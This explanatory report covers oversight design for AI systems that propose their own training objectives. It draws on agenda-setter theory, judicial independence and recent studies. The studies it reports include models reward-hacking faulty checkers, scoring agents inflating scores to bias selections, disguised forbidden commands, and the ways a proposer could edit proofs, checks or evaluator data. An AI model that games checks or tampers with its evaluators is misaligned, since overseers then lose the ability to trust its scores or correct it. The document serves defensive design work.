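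In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues studied which gaps do the most damage. They trained small language models on arithmetic with deliberately faulty checkers. Checkers that wrongly rejected correct answers mostly slowed learning. Even when a checker rejected everything in English, one model recovered by answering in Chinese.

Wrongly accepting answers was worse. One faulty checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and another any answer containing "python". According to Gupta and Joshi, the model scored 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" checker and 0.6% with the "python" checker. Adding "Certainly" did not interfere with the arithmetic, but it earned full reward, so the model had little reason to improve. To include "python", the model wrote what looked like a program and made up its output.

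Egashira and colleagues built a checker that accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one, then narrowed it to accept near misses on one side only. The narrower checker made fewer mistakes at first but led to worse results, apparently because it pushed the model to guess consistently too high or too low.

Using a correct checker once every ten training steps mostly repaired the milder failures, but preventing the collapse required using it every two steps. Even then, the models usually kept using the trigger word while also getting the arithmetic right. If the support company can do only occasional careful reviews, those reviews may limit the damage from a weak check without removing the habit the model learned from it.

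### Leaky checks that did little harm

Other experiments found that models can learn well from imperfect checks. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied a widely used set of programming tasks whose tests accept some wrong programs. He trained copies of a small language model on the same 250 tasks, rewarding half of them using the original tests, about three per task, and the other half using a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Zhang fixed his main hypotheses and methods before collecting data.

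The copies trained on the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. On tasks that neither group had seen, they did only 0.20 points worse, and the loss was likely below 0.75 points according to the statistical analysis. The weak tests had inflated the training scores but done little measurable damage to the models' ability.

Zhang also examined all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. About 48% were actually wrong, and the rest failed for other reasons, such as mistakes in the larger set.

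The share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow during training, and untrained models already wrote many of the same wrong programs. The models were being rewarded for mistakes they already made, not for exploiting new gaps in the checks. They had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the main experiment lasted 400 training steps. A larger model might find gaps that these did not.

The study also offers an easy way to find weak checks before using them. Zhang had an untrained model write 16 solutions to each task and looked for solutions that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. The results predicted well which tasks would produce undeserved rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 tasks would have removed about half of those rewards. The support company could likewise collect drafts that pass its checks, test them much more thoroughly,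 and repair the rules that let through the most bad drafts.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also trained a model to write programs, but they reversed some of the test results at random. With up to 20% of results reversed, the average score stayed within 1 percentage point of the score after error-free training, and with 30% it stayed within about 2. The uncertainty is larger than these differences, and at 20% the true loss could be as much as 2.9 points.

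Their main experiment reversed the results for all of a model's attempts at a task together. The model learns by comparing those attempts, so a reversal teaches it to prefer the worse ones. If a share p of the groups is reversed, the average lesson has a strength of

(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

compared with error-free training. At p = 0.2 the lesson is 60% as strong and still points the right way. At p = 0.5 the right and wrong lessons cancel out.

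This calculation works because the errors are random. Plesner and colleagues say that their controlled experiments do not model a checker's lasting blind spots. A fixed check makes the same mistake every time it sees the same draft, so if it approves the ten-day promise once, it will always approve it, and the proposer can learn to rely on that.

Gupta and Joshi reconcile most of these findings by concluding that the damage depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find the error and reproduce it. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, and 44 of the 46 training studies they reviewed used a Qwen model. Still, their conclusion helps the support company decide how much to spend on its checks. If the proposer gets no reward for approvals and no feedback on rejections, a check with a few gaps may be good enough. If it gets either one, the company should assume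 that it will eventually find the gaps, because Wahi's optimizer used feedback alone to find the keywords that the judge scored highly.

### Impossible to persuade, unable to understand

A fixed rule isn't affected by how convincing a draft sounds, so it avoids a serious weakness of language-model judges. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which a single symbol or a stock opening phrase could win approval. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, such responses won approval 80.6% of the time on average. A fixed rule also gives the same verdict each time, so the company can run it on old drafts and see which ones it would have stopped. But models can still find its gaps by trial and error, as the train puzzles showed.

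The rule is unaffected by a patch's wording, but it also cannot judge what the words mean. Wahi gives an example in which even the full text of a patch is not enough to judge it. The patch tells an agent to reject contracts longer than a certain number of months. This instruction is sound if the number comes from a professional standard, but arbitrary if the optimizer picked it because three failed training cases happened to exceed it. The patch may be worded identically in both cases, so someone has to know where the number came from and whether it would hold for other contracts.

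A system can use language models for interpretation and leave the verdict to fixed code. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), Sun, Chen and colleagues use language models to work out what a task requires, propose tests and run them. Ordinary code then combines the results into a verdict, and a test that could not be completed never counts as a pass. The model that writes the final requirements does not see the candidate's account of its work, so the candidate cannot use that account to get easier requirements.

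In one task, an agent had to write a fast program to solve a matrix problem, and every answer had to satisfy a stated equation. The agent's program passed the benchmark's tests, which checked only one random matrix of each size. Sun and colleagues' system tried 4,083 inputs and found one for which the equation failed. They call this reward hacking, although it could also be an ordinary bug. The agent had seen a similar failure in its own tests and left the code unchanged.

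They also compared their system with having the same language model score each candidate. On 36 tasks that had both passing and failing candidates, their system picked a passing one 30 times and the scoring model 24 times. But on two of the tasks, the system misinterpreted a requirement by reading it too literally and rejected the only passing candidate. In a separate test, an agent that received the verdicts while it worked took about ten times as long.

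The support company could use a cheaper version of this arrangement. For each draft, a language model would list ways an agent might score well while leaving customers worse off, and suggest a test for each. A person would decide which tests to adopt, and software would apply them. The model might well suggest that the agent could get around the seven-day window by quoting long waits. The company could then follow its simulated customers for sixty days and reject the draft if more of them came back, regardless of how well the proposer had argued for it.

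## Limiting the proposer's control over the choices offered

Even an approver that no argument can sway can choose only among the objectives it receives. If the support company's proposer writes all of them, it can shape much of the outcome without hiding anything or breaking a rule, because it only has to submit a draft that is no worse than the alternative. Political scientists call this power agenda control.

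### One proposal, take it or leave it

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a local official, called the setter, who wants to spend as much as possible and puts a single budget to a vote. Voters cannot propose a budget of their own, and if they reject the setter's, a fallback fixed by law applies.

To apply the model to the support company, suppose its possible objectives differ only in how much weight they give to speed, from 0 to 10. The approver thinks 4 is best and prefers weights closer to 4 over those further away. The default objective has a weight of 1, so customers wait too long. The proposer wants the highest weight it can get.

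The default is 3 below the approver's ideal, so the approver will accept anything up to 3 above it. The proposer therefore submits 7 and gets it. The approver has gained nothing, because 7 is as far from 4 as 1 was. For an ideal a and a lower default d, the highest weight that passes is

a + (a − d) = 2a − d.

| Default | Weight that ends up in force |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 |
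| 5 | 5, because the proposer never offers less |

An approver that could pick any weight would always choose 4. When the default is 1, this approver ends up with 7, even though it has its own standard, a real veto and perfect judgement.

Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on a new one, even though the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the state of the old one. If the old bridge is bad enough, every voter in the example would prefer a cheaper bridge to the one they approve.

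They also warned about a plan, then before Congress, to review government programmes from a base of zero every five years. The plan was meant to cut waste, but it could help an agency whose work people need, because rejecting the agency's proposal would leave no programme at all. The company would make the same mistake if it let each objective expire every quarter.

The setter model assumes that the proposer has different goals from the approver and knows how much the approver will accept. A language model that is only trying to write a good objective is not a setter in this sense. It can become one if training rewards it for speed, and it can learn how much the approver will accept from retry loops like PROCTOR's.

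### A better default in Oregon

Oregon's school budgets provided a test. State law let each district raise, without a vote, an amount based on its 1916 spending. In many districts this amount was tiny or zero, so voters who rejected a budget risked leaving schools with almost no money.

In May 1987, 56% of Oregon voters approved a measure that let districts levy up to the last amount voters had approved, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon 1987 ballot measures*. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal's *The twilight of the setter?* compared budgets before and after the change and found that this "safety net" sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. The evidence comes from one state, and from voters rather than software, but it concerns the fallback, which is the part of the model that a company can most easily change.

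The last row of the table shows a drawback of using the last approved version as the default. If the proposer once gets a weight of 7 approved, 7 becomes the default, and the proposer has no reason to suggest anything lower. The company should therefore let a person choose and revise the default.

### Repeated proposals to a panel

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that a panel of approvers can be easier to steer than a single approver. In its model, an agenda setter makes a series of proposals. A majority accepts or rejects each one, and the winner becomes the default for the next round. Only the policy left after the last round takes effect.

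One of their examples has four policies and three voters. Here the voters are approvers, and W, X, Y and Z are objectives.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | W | X | Y | Z |
| Approver 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
| Approver 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| Approver 3 | Y | Z | W | X |

The default objective is Z, and there are three rounds. The proposer first submits Y, which approvers 2 and 3 prefer to Z. It then submits X, which approvers 1 and 2 prefer to Y, and finally W, which approvers 1 and 3 prefer to X. The panel ends up with W, although all three approvers prefer Z to W.

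The approvers end up with W even if they look ahead. In the first round, they can work out that accepting Y leads to W. Rejecting it leads to X, because the proposer then has only two rounds left to move them from Z. Approvers 1 and 3 prefer W to X, so they accept Y, and the panel never faces a choice between W and Z.

Ali and colleagues prove that a setter with enough rounds gets her favourite policy from any starting point if the choice is "manipulable", meaning that for every policy except her favourite, there is another that both she and a majority prefer. The setter must also be able to adapt each proposal to what has already passed. A proposer in an AI loop can usually do this, but the other conditions hold only in some loops.

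This result does not apply to a single approver with a consistent ranking, because no proposal can beat the approver's favourite. The proposer might still move the outcome from 1 to 7, as in the setter model, but could not make the approver worse off than under the default.

A language-model judge may not rank options consistently. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent versions of a voting dilemma. The models chose one particular option 4.3% of the time in one version and 68.8% in the other. A judge this sensitive to wording might accept a series of changes that it would have rejected if they were proposed together, although the dilemma did not involve approving objectives.

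A fixed rule that ranks objectives by a single number cannot produce a cycle. But a rule that accepts any draft that improves at least two of three measures is a majority vote among those measures, and a proposer can use it to get from Z to W, just as with the panel.

The setter's power also depends on the number of issues. With only one, such as the weight on speed, that power has a limit. Ali and colleagues show that with three or more, the choice is almost always manipulable in the standard model of voting, so a setter gains from bundling issues. Most written objectives cover many issues, but requiring each draft to change only one makes bundling harder.

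The theorem also requires a known last round. *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration* (Diermeier and Fong, 2008) finds that a setter has less power when she can always reopen what has passed. In the example, a panel that looks ahead would then stop at Y, because it would know that accepting X leads to W. Most loops that revise objectives have no fixed end, although a launch date could create one.

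This protection works only if approvers look ahead. If they compare each draft only with the current version, they will accept Y, X and W in turn, with or without a deadline. The company can prevent this by having them also compare each draft with a fixed reference objective. If Z is the reference, the panel accepts Y but rejects X, because approvers 1 and 3 prefer Z to X.

### Leaving options out, ranking them and describing them

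A proposer that draws up the list can leave out good options, inflate its favourites' scores, or describe its favourites more attractively than the rest. To address this, de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz propose dividing the work as follows.

1. A generator with fixed rules draws up more options than the approver needs. The AI agent cannot remove any.
2. The agent scores each option and gives reasons for and against it.
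3. A fixed program removes options that break the rules, limits how widely the scores can spread and keeps some variety. It then picks a few by a weighted lottery, using random numbers that the agent cannot see while scoring.
4. A final check blocks any option that lacks arguments on both sides or required information, such as its risks. It also shuffles the order.

They tested the system on 15 finance tasks, in which it chose from a small pool of AI agents. An attack succeeded if it biased the options presented without being blocked. The averages below include versions of the system with some protections weakened or switched off.

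| Attack by the scoring agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Inflating the scores of favoured options | 83.3% |
| Setting every score just above the pass mark | 74.8% |
| Varying scores to probe the lottery | 34.4% |
| Giving one-sided reasons | 30.0% |
| Trying to influence the order | 0.0% |

With all the protections on, attacks still succeeded 45.3% of the time, compared with 48.0% without the final check. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz ran most combinations only a few times, so small differences between versions may be due to chance. They conclude that the system stops an agent from guaranteeing an outcome, though not from making it more likely. But the agent's best attack worked five times out of six, so it kept much of its power.

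They did not test attacks that leave options out, because the agent had no way to remove any. That design is sensible when the options already exist, as they did here. However, someone has to write an objective, and a generator with fixed rules can only combine parts that people give it. The support company could have a program combine measures such as solved problems, returning customers and waiting time in different proportions. The program could not invent a new measure, but it would stop the proposer from keeping a known one off the list.

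The tests also involved no human readers, so they don't show whether balanced reasons make people harder to steer. The problem may arise without a deliberate attack. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) first made language models pick a side on a question, then asked them in a new conversation to help a user who leaned towards one side. Models from different developers varied widely in how much their own choice affected their advice. The company can avoid much of this influence by giving the approver the objective and its test results without the proposer's case for it.

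A selector that learns from results can also narrow the choice by itself. A follow-up paper, *Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026), found that a selector rewarded for correct choices came to pick one option almost every time. Fixed limits on how often it could favour any option prevented this. The experiment assumed that feedback was always correct. With feedback from a flawed measure such as ticket time, the selector might settle just as firmly on a bad objective.

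### A cautious option in every comparison

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the default a larger role. In their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, the options always include a cautious baseline. Several overseers, which can be small language models, score every option. The system then calculates

net score = U − λ × Δ

and picks the option with the highest result. U is how much the agent favours the option. Δ adds up how far each overseer's score for the option differs from its score for the baseline, and λ sets how much that difference counts.

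Suppose a draft has U = 0.9 and Δ = 0.6, while the baseline has U = 0.2 and a Δ that is always zero. At λ = 1, the draft's net score is 0.3, so it beats the baseline's 0.2. At λ = 1.5, the draft's net score falls to zero and the baseline wins.

The system adjusts λ after each result. If the target is harm in 5% of cases and the step size is 0.3, a harmful result raises λ by 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285, and a harmless one lowers it by 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015. Nineteen harmless results therefore cancel one harmful one, which pushes the rate of harm towards 5%.

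Overman and Bayati tested this on 300 programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each, and about half the time they secretly told it to put a security flaw in the most thorough one. The least thorough solution was the baseline. The overseers were ten calls to a weaker model.

| Rule | Flawed solutions chosen | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the baseline | 0.0% | 12.0% |
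| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system kept harm close to the 5% target, but it solved only about half as many tasks as the agent did without oversight. In a text game with moral choices, a 15% target reduced violations from 21.5% to 12.7% without reducing the agent's reward.

In the programming test, U depended on how much work had gone into a solution, so the agent could not inflate U. The results therefore don't show how the method would perform under the attack that worked best against de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz's system.

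The method's guarantee assumes that the baseline does no harm. If the baseline were the ticket clock, the system would protect it even from improvements, because Δ counts any difference from the baseline, whether good or bad.

The guarantee also needs many decisions. After n of them, the rate of harm is at most

α + ((λ_max − λ_start) / η + 1) / n

where α is the target, η is the step size and λ_max is the level at which the baseline always wins. If λ starts at 0 and λ_max is 1.2, the limit with a 5% target is 6.7% after 300 decisions but 47% after 12. A company that approves one objective a month would get almost no protection from the guarantee in its first year.

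### Comparing the remedies

The speed example gives a rough comparison of the remedies. The approver's ideal is again 4, the proposer wants as much speed as possible, and the default is 1 unless the table lists a different one.

| Remedy | Weight approved | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | |
| A rival proposer | Between 4 and 7 | Two similar models may submit the same draft |
| A required candidate with weight 5 | 5 | Someone has to write a good one |
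| A default of 3 | 5 | Someone has to keep it up to date |
| One attempt only | 7, or less if the proposer doesn't know the limit | The approver cannot wait for a better offer |
| Amendment by the approver | 4 | Nobody reviews the amendment |

A rival proposer helps only if it gains by offering the approver something better. If the first proposer offers a weight of 7, the rival could offer 6, and further rounds of competition could bring the weight down to 4. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether limited competition would go that far. Asking one proposer for several drafts does not have the same effect, because it has no reason to compete with itself. *Some Simple Tests of Rational Voting and Agenda Setting* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, 2014) uses the setter model to predict that officials who may submit either one budget or two will submit one. The company could instead use two proposers,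 rewarding one for speed and the other for solved problems.

A required candidate is most useful when the current objective is bad. If the agent already works to the ticket clock, it lets the approver choose a sound objective written by a person, even if the proposer never suggests one. Once a good default is in place, it does more than a required candidate, because it also protects customers when the approver rejects every option.

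Limiting resubmission keeps the proposer from learning what the approver will accept. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022) shows how even a rejected offer can help a proposer, through a tactic called leapfrogging. Suppose the default is 0, the proposer's ideal is 10 and the approver's ideal is either 4 or 6. If the proposer asks for 10 but would settle for 8, an approver with an ideal of 6 will wait for the 8. So the proposer first offers 1. An approver with an ideal of 4 accepts, because 1 is better than the default and the next offer will be 10. An approver with an ideal of 6 refuses, because it prefers 10 to 1. The proposer learns from the refusal which approver it faces and can then hold out for 10.

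Limiting attempts also has a drawback. *Sequential referenda with sophisticated voters* (Rosenthal and Zame, 2022) studies voters who know that a second proposal will follow if they reject the first. These voters can hold out for something better, which they couldn't do if the first offer were final. When the approver is a program that applies a fixed rule, it passes any draft that meets the rule's conditions, so the company loses little by limiting attempts.

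An approver that can amend proposals can choose the version it rates best, but its changes may go unreviewed. The company can limit that risk by letting the approver change numbers but not words. For example, if the proposer submits a weight of 7 and the default is 1, a program could test every whole number from 1 to 7 on simulated customers and approve the one that leaves the fewest problems unsolved.

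## Putting the approver out of the proposer's reach

These limits on the proposer all fail if it can change the approver. Suppose the support company's rule rejects any objective under which more simulated customers return with the same problem. A proposer with access to the company's files could shorten the period for counting returns, replace the difficult simulated customers with easy ones, or turn the check off.

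Courts have a similar weakness, because the politicians whom judges restrain often appoint them, pay them and write the rules they work under.

### What keeps a judge independent

Hamilton wanted permanent tenure for judges because he thought the other branches could easily overpower or influence the courts. Judges on short terms, he argued, would try to please whoever could reappoint them, whether that was one branch, both branches or the voters.

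A company can create the same pressure without giving any orders. If it tries five language-model judges and keeps the one that rejects the fewest drafts, it has selected for leniency.

Hamilton turned next to judges' pay, writing in *The Federalist 79* (1788) that "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will." Some state constitutions had promised judges "permanent" salaries, but the wording was vague enough for legislatures to evade. The US Constitution instead lets Congress raise a judge's pay but not cut it while the judge serves. Hamilton opposed setting a fixed sum in the Constitution, because a salary that was generous at the time might be inadequate fifty years later.

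A software approver needs computing time and data instead of a salary. The company could cut the number of simulated customers from 200 to 10 without changing its rule about returning customers. If a draft caused 10% of customers to return, there would be a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of the ten did, in which case the draft would pass however good the current objective was. A rule like Hamilton's would set a minimum number of simulated customers that staff could raise but not lower.

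Congress can impeach and remove judges for misconduct. Hamilton opposed removing them for inability, because nobody knew how to measure mental ability and the attempt would let people reward friends and punish enemies. That argument is weaker for software, because a company can test an approver on drafts already known to be good or bad and decide in advance how many mistakes would justify replacing it. The proposer's team should not choose the test drafts.

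Britain divides control over monetary policy differently. The government sets an inflation target, and a committee at the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it. The Treasury can override the committee only in extreme economic circumstances, and it must put the order before Parliament. The company's managers could likewise decide what counts as good service but have no say in whether a particular draft passes, except through an override that everyone can see.

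### Independence on paper and in practice

Feld and Voigt (2003), in *Economic Growth and Judicial Independence*, tested whether formal protections are associated with better results. They scored countries separately on legal guarantees of judicial independence and on judges' independence in practice. According to *Constitutional Rigidity and Judicial Independence*, a book chapter that reviews this research, the legal score combines twelve indicators and the practical score eight, and both rely on expert surveys.

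Across 57 countries, judicial independence in practice was correlated with faster economic growth, but judicial independence in law was not. Voigt, Gutmann and Feld (2014) found the same with newer data in *Economic Growth and Judicial Independence, a Dozen Years On*. These correlations don't establish that independent courts cause growth.

Studies disagree about whether written protections help produce independence in practice. The chapter cites one that found written rules to be the best predictor of actual independence, and others that found no relationship or a negative one. Measurement is part of the problem, since two indexes meant to capture judges' autonomy had a correlation of only 0.15. Feld and Voigt also counted any change to the formal rules as a sign of low independence in practice, so their scores for formal and actual independence are not fully separate.

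Melton and Ginsburg (2014), in *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?*, looked at individual protections instead of a total score. Only the rules on selecting and removing judges made courts more independent in practice, and they worked in combination. The effect was strongest in authoritarian regimes and where other institutions checked the executive. Protected pay, which Hamilton valued highly, did not make courts more independent in practice.

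Combining protection from dismissal with careful selection makes sense because a government could undermine either one alone, by appointing only loyalists or by dismissing anyone who disagrees. For the same reason, the company should keep the proposer's team from choosing or removing the approver.

The chapter measures independence by how often a court strikes down the policies of the government in office. A ruling against President Obama's health-care law would have counted while he was president, but not under President Trump, who opposed the law. The company could likewise count how often its approver rejects drafts that managers wanted, because an approver might reject hundreds of careless drafts without ever stopping one that anybody important supported.

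### Who controls each part of the approver

Each protection for judges corresponds to a question about the approver.

| Protection | Question | Weak answer | Stronger answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Who writes the checks? | The proposer, along with its draft | Someone outside the proposer's team, before seeing any draft |
| Control of the rules | Who can edit them? | Anyone who can edit the agent's instructions | Two named people from different teams |
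| Pay | Who supplies the data and computing time? | The support agent, which records whether it solved each problem | A system that the agent and proposer cannot write to |
| Tenure and removal | Who can switch the approver off? | The manager whose target it is blocking | Someone with no stake in that target |
| Appeals | Who hears objections to a rejection? | Another model that the proposer can instruct | A person who sees the draft and the rule it failed |

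The data the approver relies on are easy to overlook. A rule that nobody can edit will still approve the wrong objectives if the support agent can mark its own tickets as solved.

Someone will eventually need to switch the approver off for repairs. The default objective should then stay in force until the approver is working again. If draft objectives could take effect without approval during an outage, the proposer's team would benefit whenever the approver failed.

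### A form that cannot name the safeguards

*Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (Feng, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes Steward, a system that can rewrite some of its own instructions but not its safeguards. Steward uses nine language-model agents to trade American shares. It ran for 102 trading days in 2026 with live prices and $100,000 of simulated money.

Steward has an "invariant core" that its self-improvement process cannot change. The core contains the code that calculates orders and the code that blocks risky ones, such as a purchase that would put more than 20% of the portfolio into one holding. It also contains the instructions for two agents, one that audits risk and one that reviews existing holdings.

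Each quarter, another language model reads the trading record and proposes up to three changes to the remaining agents' instructions. It must submit them through a form, where the field for the agent's name accepts only the six agents whose instructions may change. The model therefore can't submit a proposal to relax the risk manager's instructions, so the gate never has to reject one.

The form also limits the length of the text and requires a justification that cites a number from the record. A program then rejects text that contains the words "never", "always" or "override", or that closely repeats an earlier addition. It cannot alter anything people wrote, and one command reverses a whole quarter's changes.

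The proposer submitted one change in each of the first two quarters:

- In the first quarter, it found that 14 of 20 purchases graded as wrong had gone ahead despite a strong warning in the news. It proposed an instruction to take such warnings into account when deciding how much to buy. The gate rejected the text because it had 282 characters and the limit was 200.
- In the second, it found that one agent kept noting the same missed opportunities without acting on them. It proposed that after three such notes about a share, the agent should recommend buying or waiting and name the obstacle. This text had 185 characters, and the gate accepted it.

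Feng and colleagues reran recorded days with and without each instruction. The rejected instruction changed purchases no more than rerunning the same instructions did, so rejecting it did no harm. That was luck, because the length limit would have blocked a valuable instruction of that length too. Before the second quarter's proposal, the limit rose to 300 characters, which would have let the rejected text through. The change may have been sensible, but an approver can become less effective if people relax whichever rule blocked the last draft.

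The accepted instruction had little effect. In 20 reruns of evenings when it applied, the agent used the requested wording 5 times, compared with none before. It mentioned 25 of 64 repeatedly missed shares, compared with 26 before, because its input didn't show how often it had missed them. The gate had checked the proposal's length, wording and target, but not whether the instruction could work.

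Neither proposal tried to weaken a safeguard, so the trial provides little evidence about a proposer that would. Such a proposer seems able to do so through the price targets. The risk manager compares each trade's possible gain with its possible loss, using a price target from an agent whose instructions can change. An instruction to set more ambitious targets would make risky trades look better without changing the core.

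Steward's measures of success are harder to influence, because code calculates them from market prices. One agent had judged 134 of 163 sales correct. But the shares that agents chose to sell earned $800 and would have earned another $19,900 if held until the end of the study.

When Feng and colleagues simulated random share purchases from 2015 to 2026, the core's rules reduced the median worst loss from 37% to 28%, but they also reduced median annual growth from 17% to 14%.

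### Changing the test to improve the score

Even a mathematical proof needs protection from the component it restrains. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes software for running AI agents that includes proofs about its own security checks. One shows that an agent cannot give a helper more permissions than the agent has. If someone changes the code so that a proof no longer holds, the software will not build.

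An agent assigned to improve the software could avoid this obstacle by editing what it has to prove. Eisenach and colleagues point out that it could weaken the theorem's statement, add an assumption or change the program that computes its score. The build would succeed, or the score would rise, even though the software had not improved.

The support company might require a proof that its reward code never awards a point for a ticket that closed before the customer replied. A proposer that could edit the statement to be proved might change "never awards a point" to "never awards more than one point", or add the assumption that every customer replies before a ticket closes. After either change, the proof could succeed for code that rewards the agent for ignoring customers.

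Eisenach and colleagues address this by putting the specification and the evaluation criteria under a permission that the improving agent does not have. Whoever holds that permission judges each candidate, including any assumptions in its proofs, against the specification and criteria. They argue for this approach from the system's design and did not test it with an agent that tried to cheat.

L3M already protects some build instructions with a method the company could copy. A person approves a file, and the software stores a fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Any later edit changes the fingerprint and cancels the approval.

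### What protection costs in useful work

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) measured how much safety such arrangements provide and how much ordinary work they prevent. In the system Jing tested, one component plans an action, and a gate with fixed rules allows it, refuses it or asks a person. Another component carries out approved actions, and an auditor reviews the log. The agent cannot write to the files that contain the rules and the log.

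The benchmark has 313 cases, including 54 ordinary tasks and 117 working attempts to disguise a forbidden command. The last arrangement in the table adds a sandbox, which uses the operating system to restrict the files the agent can change.

| Arrangement | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts directly | 98.3% | 0% |
| A gate checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
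| All the roles are separate | 30.8% | 0% |
| Separate roles and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The gate's rules blocked no ordinary tasks, but the sandbox blocked six because it allowed changes in fewer folders. A company could avoid some of these blocks by giving both the same list of allowed folders.

These figures assume that the agent approves its own request whenever the gate requires approval, so the zeros leave out the time people would spend answering. The 7.7% also comes partly from a model of how the sandbox behaves. When Jing ran attacks against the real sandbox, a similar share had an effect (5 of 66), but the results for individual cases often differed from the model's. In one of the five, the agent deleted a file on another disk that the sandbox should have protected.

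In one attack, an agent gets a file approved and then changes it before the system runs it. When the system compared the file with the approved version just before running it, it blocked 90.3% of these and related attacks, up from 61.3%. The support company should likewise make sure that the objective it trains on is identical to the one it approved.

Running the attacks revealed four faults in the implementation that no design review had found. Courts show a similar gap between independence on paper and in practice. The company should try to edit its own rules from the proposer's account before trusting a diagram that shows the proposer cannot.

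Tighter limits can reduce agents' performance much more. Eisenach and colleagues gave agents 37 computing tasks and three attempts at each. Agents solved 27.0% of the tasks when they had only tools whose effects the software could undo or had limited in advance, and 41.7% when they could also run shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Protecting an approver of objectives should reduce performance less, because the proposer only has to submit text and never needs to change the approver's files.

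### When the protected rule is wrong

An approver that nobody can change will preserve its mistakes. New York's constitution made judges retire at sixty, and the rule stayed in force even though Hamilton believed hardly anyone still approved of it. A permanent seven-day limit on counting returning customers could do more harm, because agents could keep using the ten-day promise to get around it.

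Hamilton accepted that the people could change the constitution by a "solemn and authoritative act", but thought it bound them until they did, even if most of them wanted to break it. This made changing a rule a separate decision from applying it to a particular case.

*Constitutional Rigidity and Judicial Independence* argues that courts have more freedom to strike down laws when legislators cannot easily overturn a ruling by amending the constitution. In data from democracies, courts struck down laws more often where constitutions were harder to amend, but the rate also varied more among those countries. The chapter's explanation is that a rigid constitution lets judges resist the government, but they do so only if they disagree with it.

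The company could choose among several ways to amend its rules.

| Procedure | Time to fix a bad rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One maintainer can edit at any time | Hours | The maintainer can relax a rule to pass a favoured draft |
| Two people from different teams must agree | Days | Both may answer to the same manager |
| Every change waits 30 days | A month | A known loophole stays open for that month |
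| Tightening is immediate, loosening waits 30 days | Hours or a month | Rules pile up and block good objectives |
| Nobody can edit | Never | Every mistake is permanent |

The fourth procedure resembles the rule that judges' pay can rise but not fall, and it suits a company that is more worried about bad objectives than about losing good ones. A change counts as tightening only if every draft that would have failed under the old rules also fails under the new ones. Adding a sixty-day test to the seven-day one qualifies, but replacing the seven-day test with a sixty-day one does not, because a draft that causes more returns in the first week but fewer overall would then pass.

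A looser rule should apply only to drafts submitted after it takes effect. Otherwise, the easiest way to get a rejected draft approved would be to amend the rule that blocked it. Repeatedly tightening the rules will eventually block good objectives, so the company should also regularly schedule reviews of which rules to relax.

### Evaluators that change with the agent

Some developers would rather let the evaluator improve alongside the agent than wait for people to amend it. This is worth trying because proposers that learn will keep finding gaps in a fixed check, as the models did with the train puzzles, and an evaluator that also learns might close those gaps sooner.

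The drawback is that nobody can tell from the score alone whether the agent has improved. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of systems that revise their own methods of improvement, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn that when such a system also revises its evaluation criteria, a higher score may reflect a change in what the score measures.

Suppose the support agent scored 70 last year and scores 85 this year, but the evaluator has changed too. The company can separate the effects of the two changes by scoring both versions of the agent with both versions of the evaluator.

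| | Last year's evaluator | This year's evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's agent | 70 | 88 |
| This year's agent | 66 | 85 |

The old agent scores 18 points higher on the new evaluator than on the old one (88 − 70), and the new agent scores 3 points lower than the old agent on the new evaluator (85 − 88). The reported gain of 15 points comes from the change of evaluator, since the new agent scores lower than the old one on both evaluators. The company can make this comparison only if it has kept the old evaluator and the old agent.

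Fixing a faulty evaluator may not undo the harm it has already done. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent rewrote another agent's instructions using results from a tampered benchmark. Some of the tasks used security certificates that no outside authority had verified, and the rewriting agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. After repairing an evaluator, the company should therefore recheck the objectives it approved earlier.

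A fixed evaluator also goes out of date. If the company starts selling a new product, last year's simulated customers will never ask about it, and a lower score from them may not matter. The company could keep the fixed rules and add a learning evaluator that, like Wahi's judge, cannot override a failed check.

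## Checking that proposer and approver do not fail together

An approver may pass the proposer's bad objectives even if the proposer cannot edit it or switch it off. The two may make the same errors without any motive, or they may collude, but only if both benefit from passing a bad objective.

Suppose the support company's approver passes the instruction that promises every customer a fix in ten days. If neither component detected the trick, the company needs an approver that misses different things than the proposer does. But if training rewarded the approver for passing drafts, a more perceptive approver trained the same way would pass it too, so the company has to change the reward.

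### How shared errors weaken a second opinion

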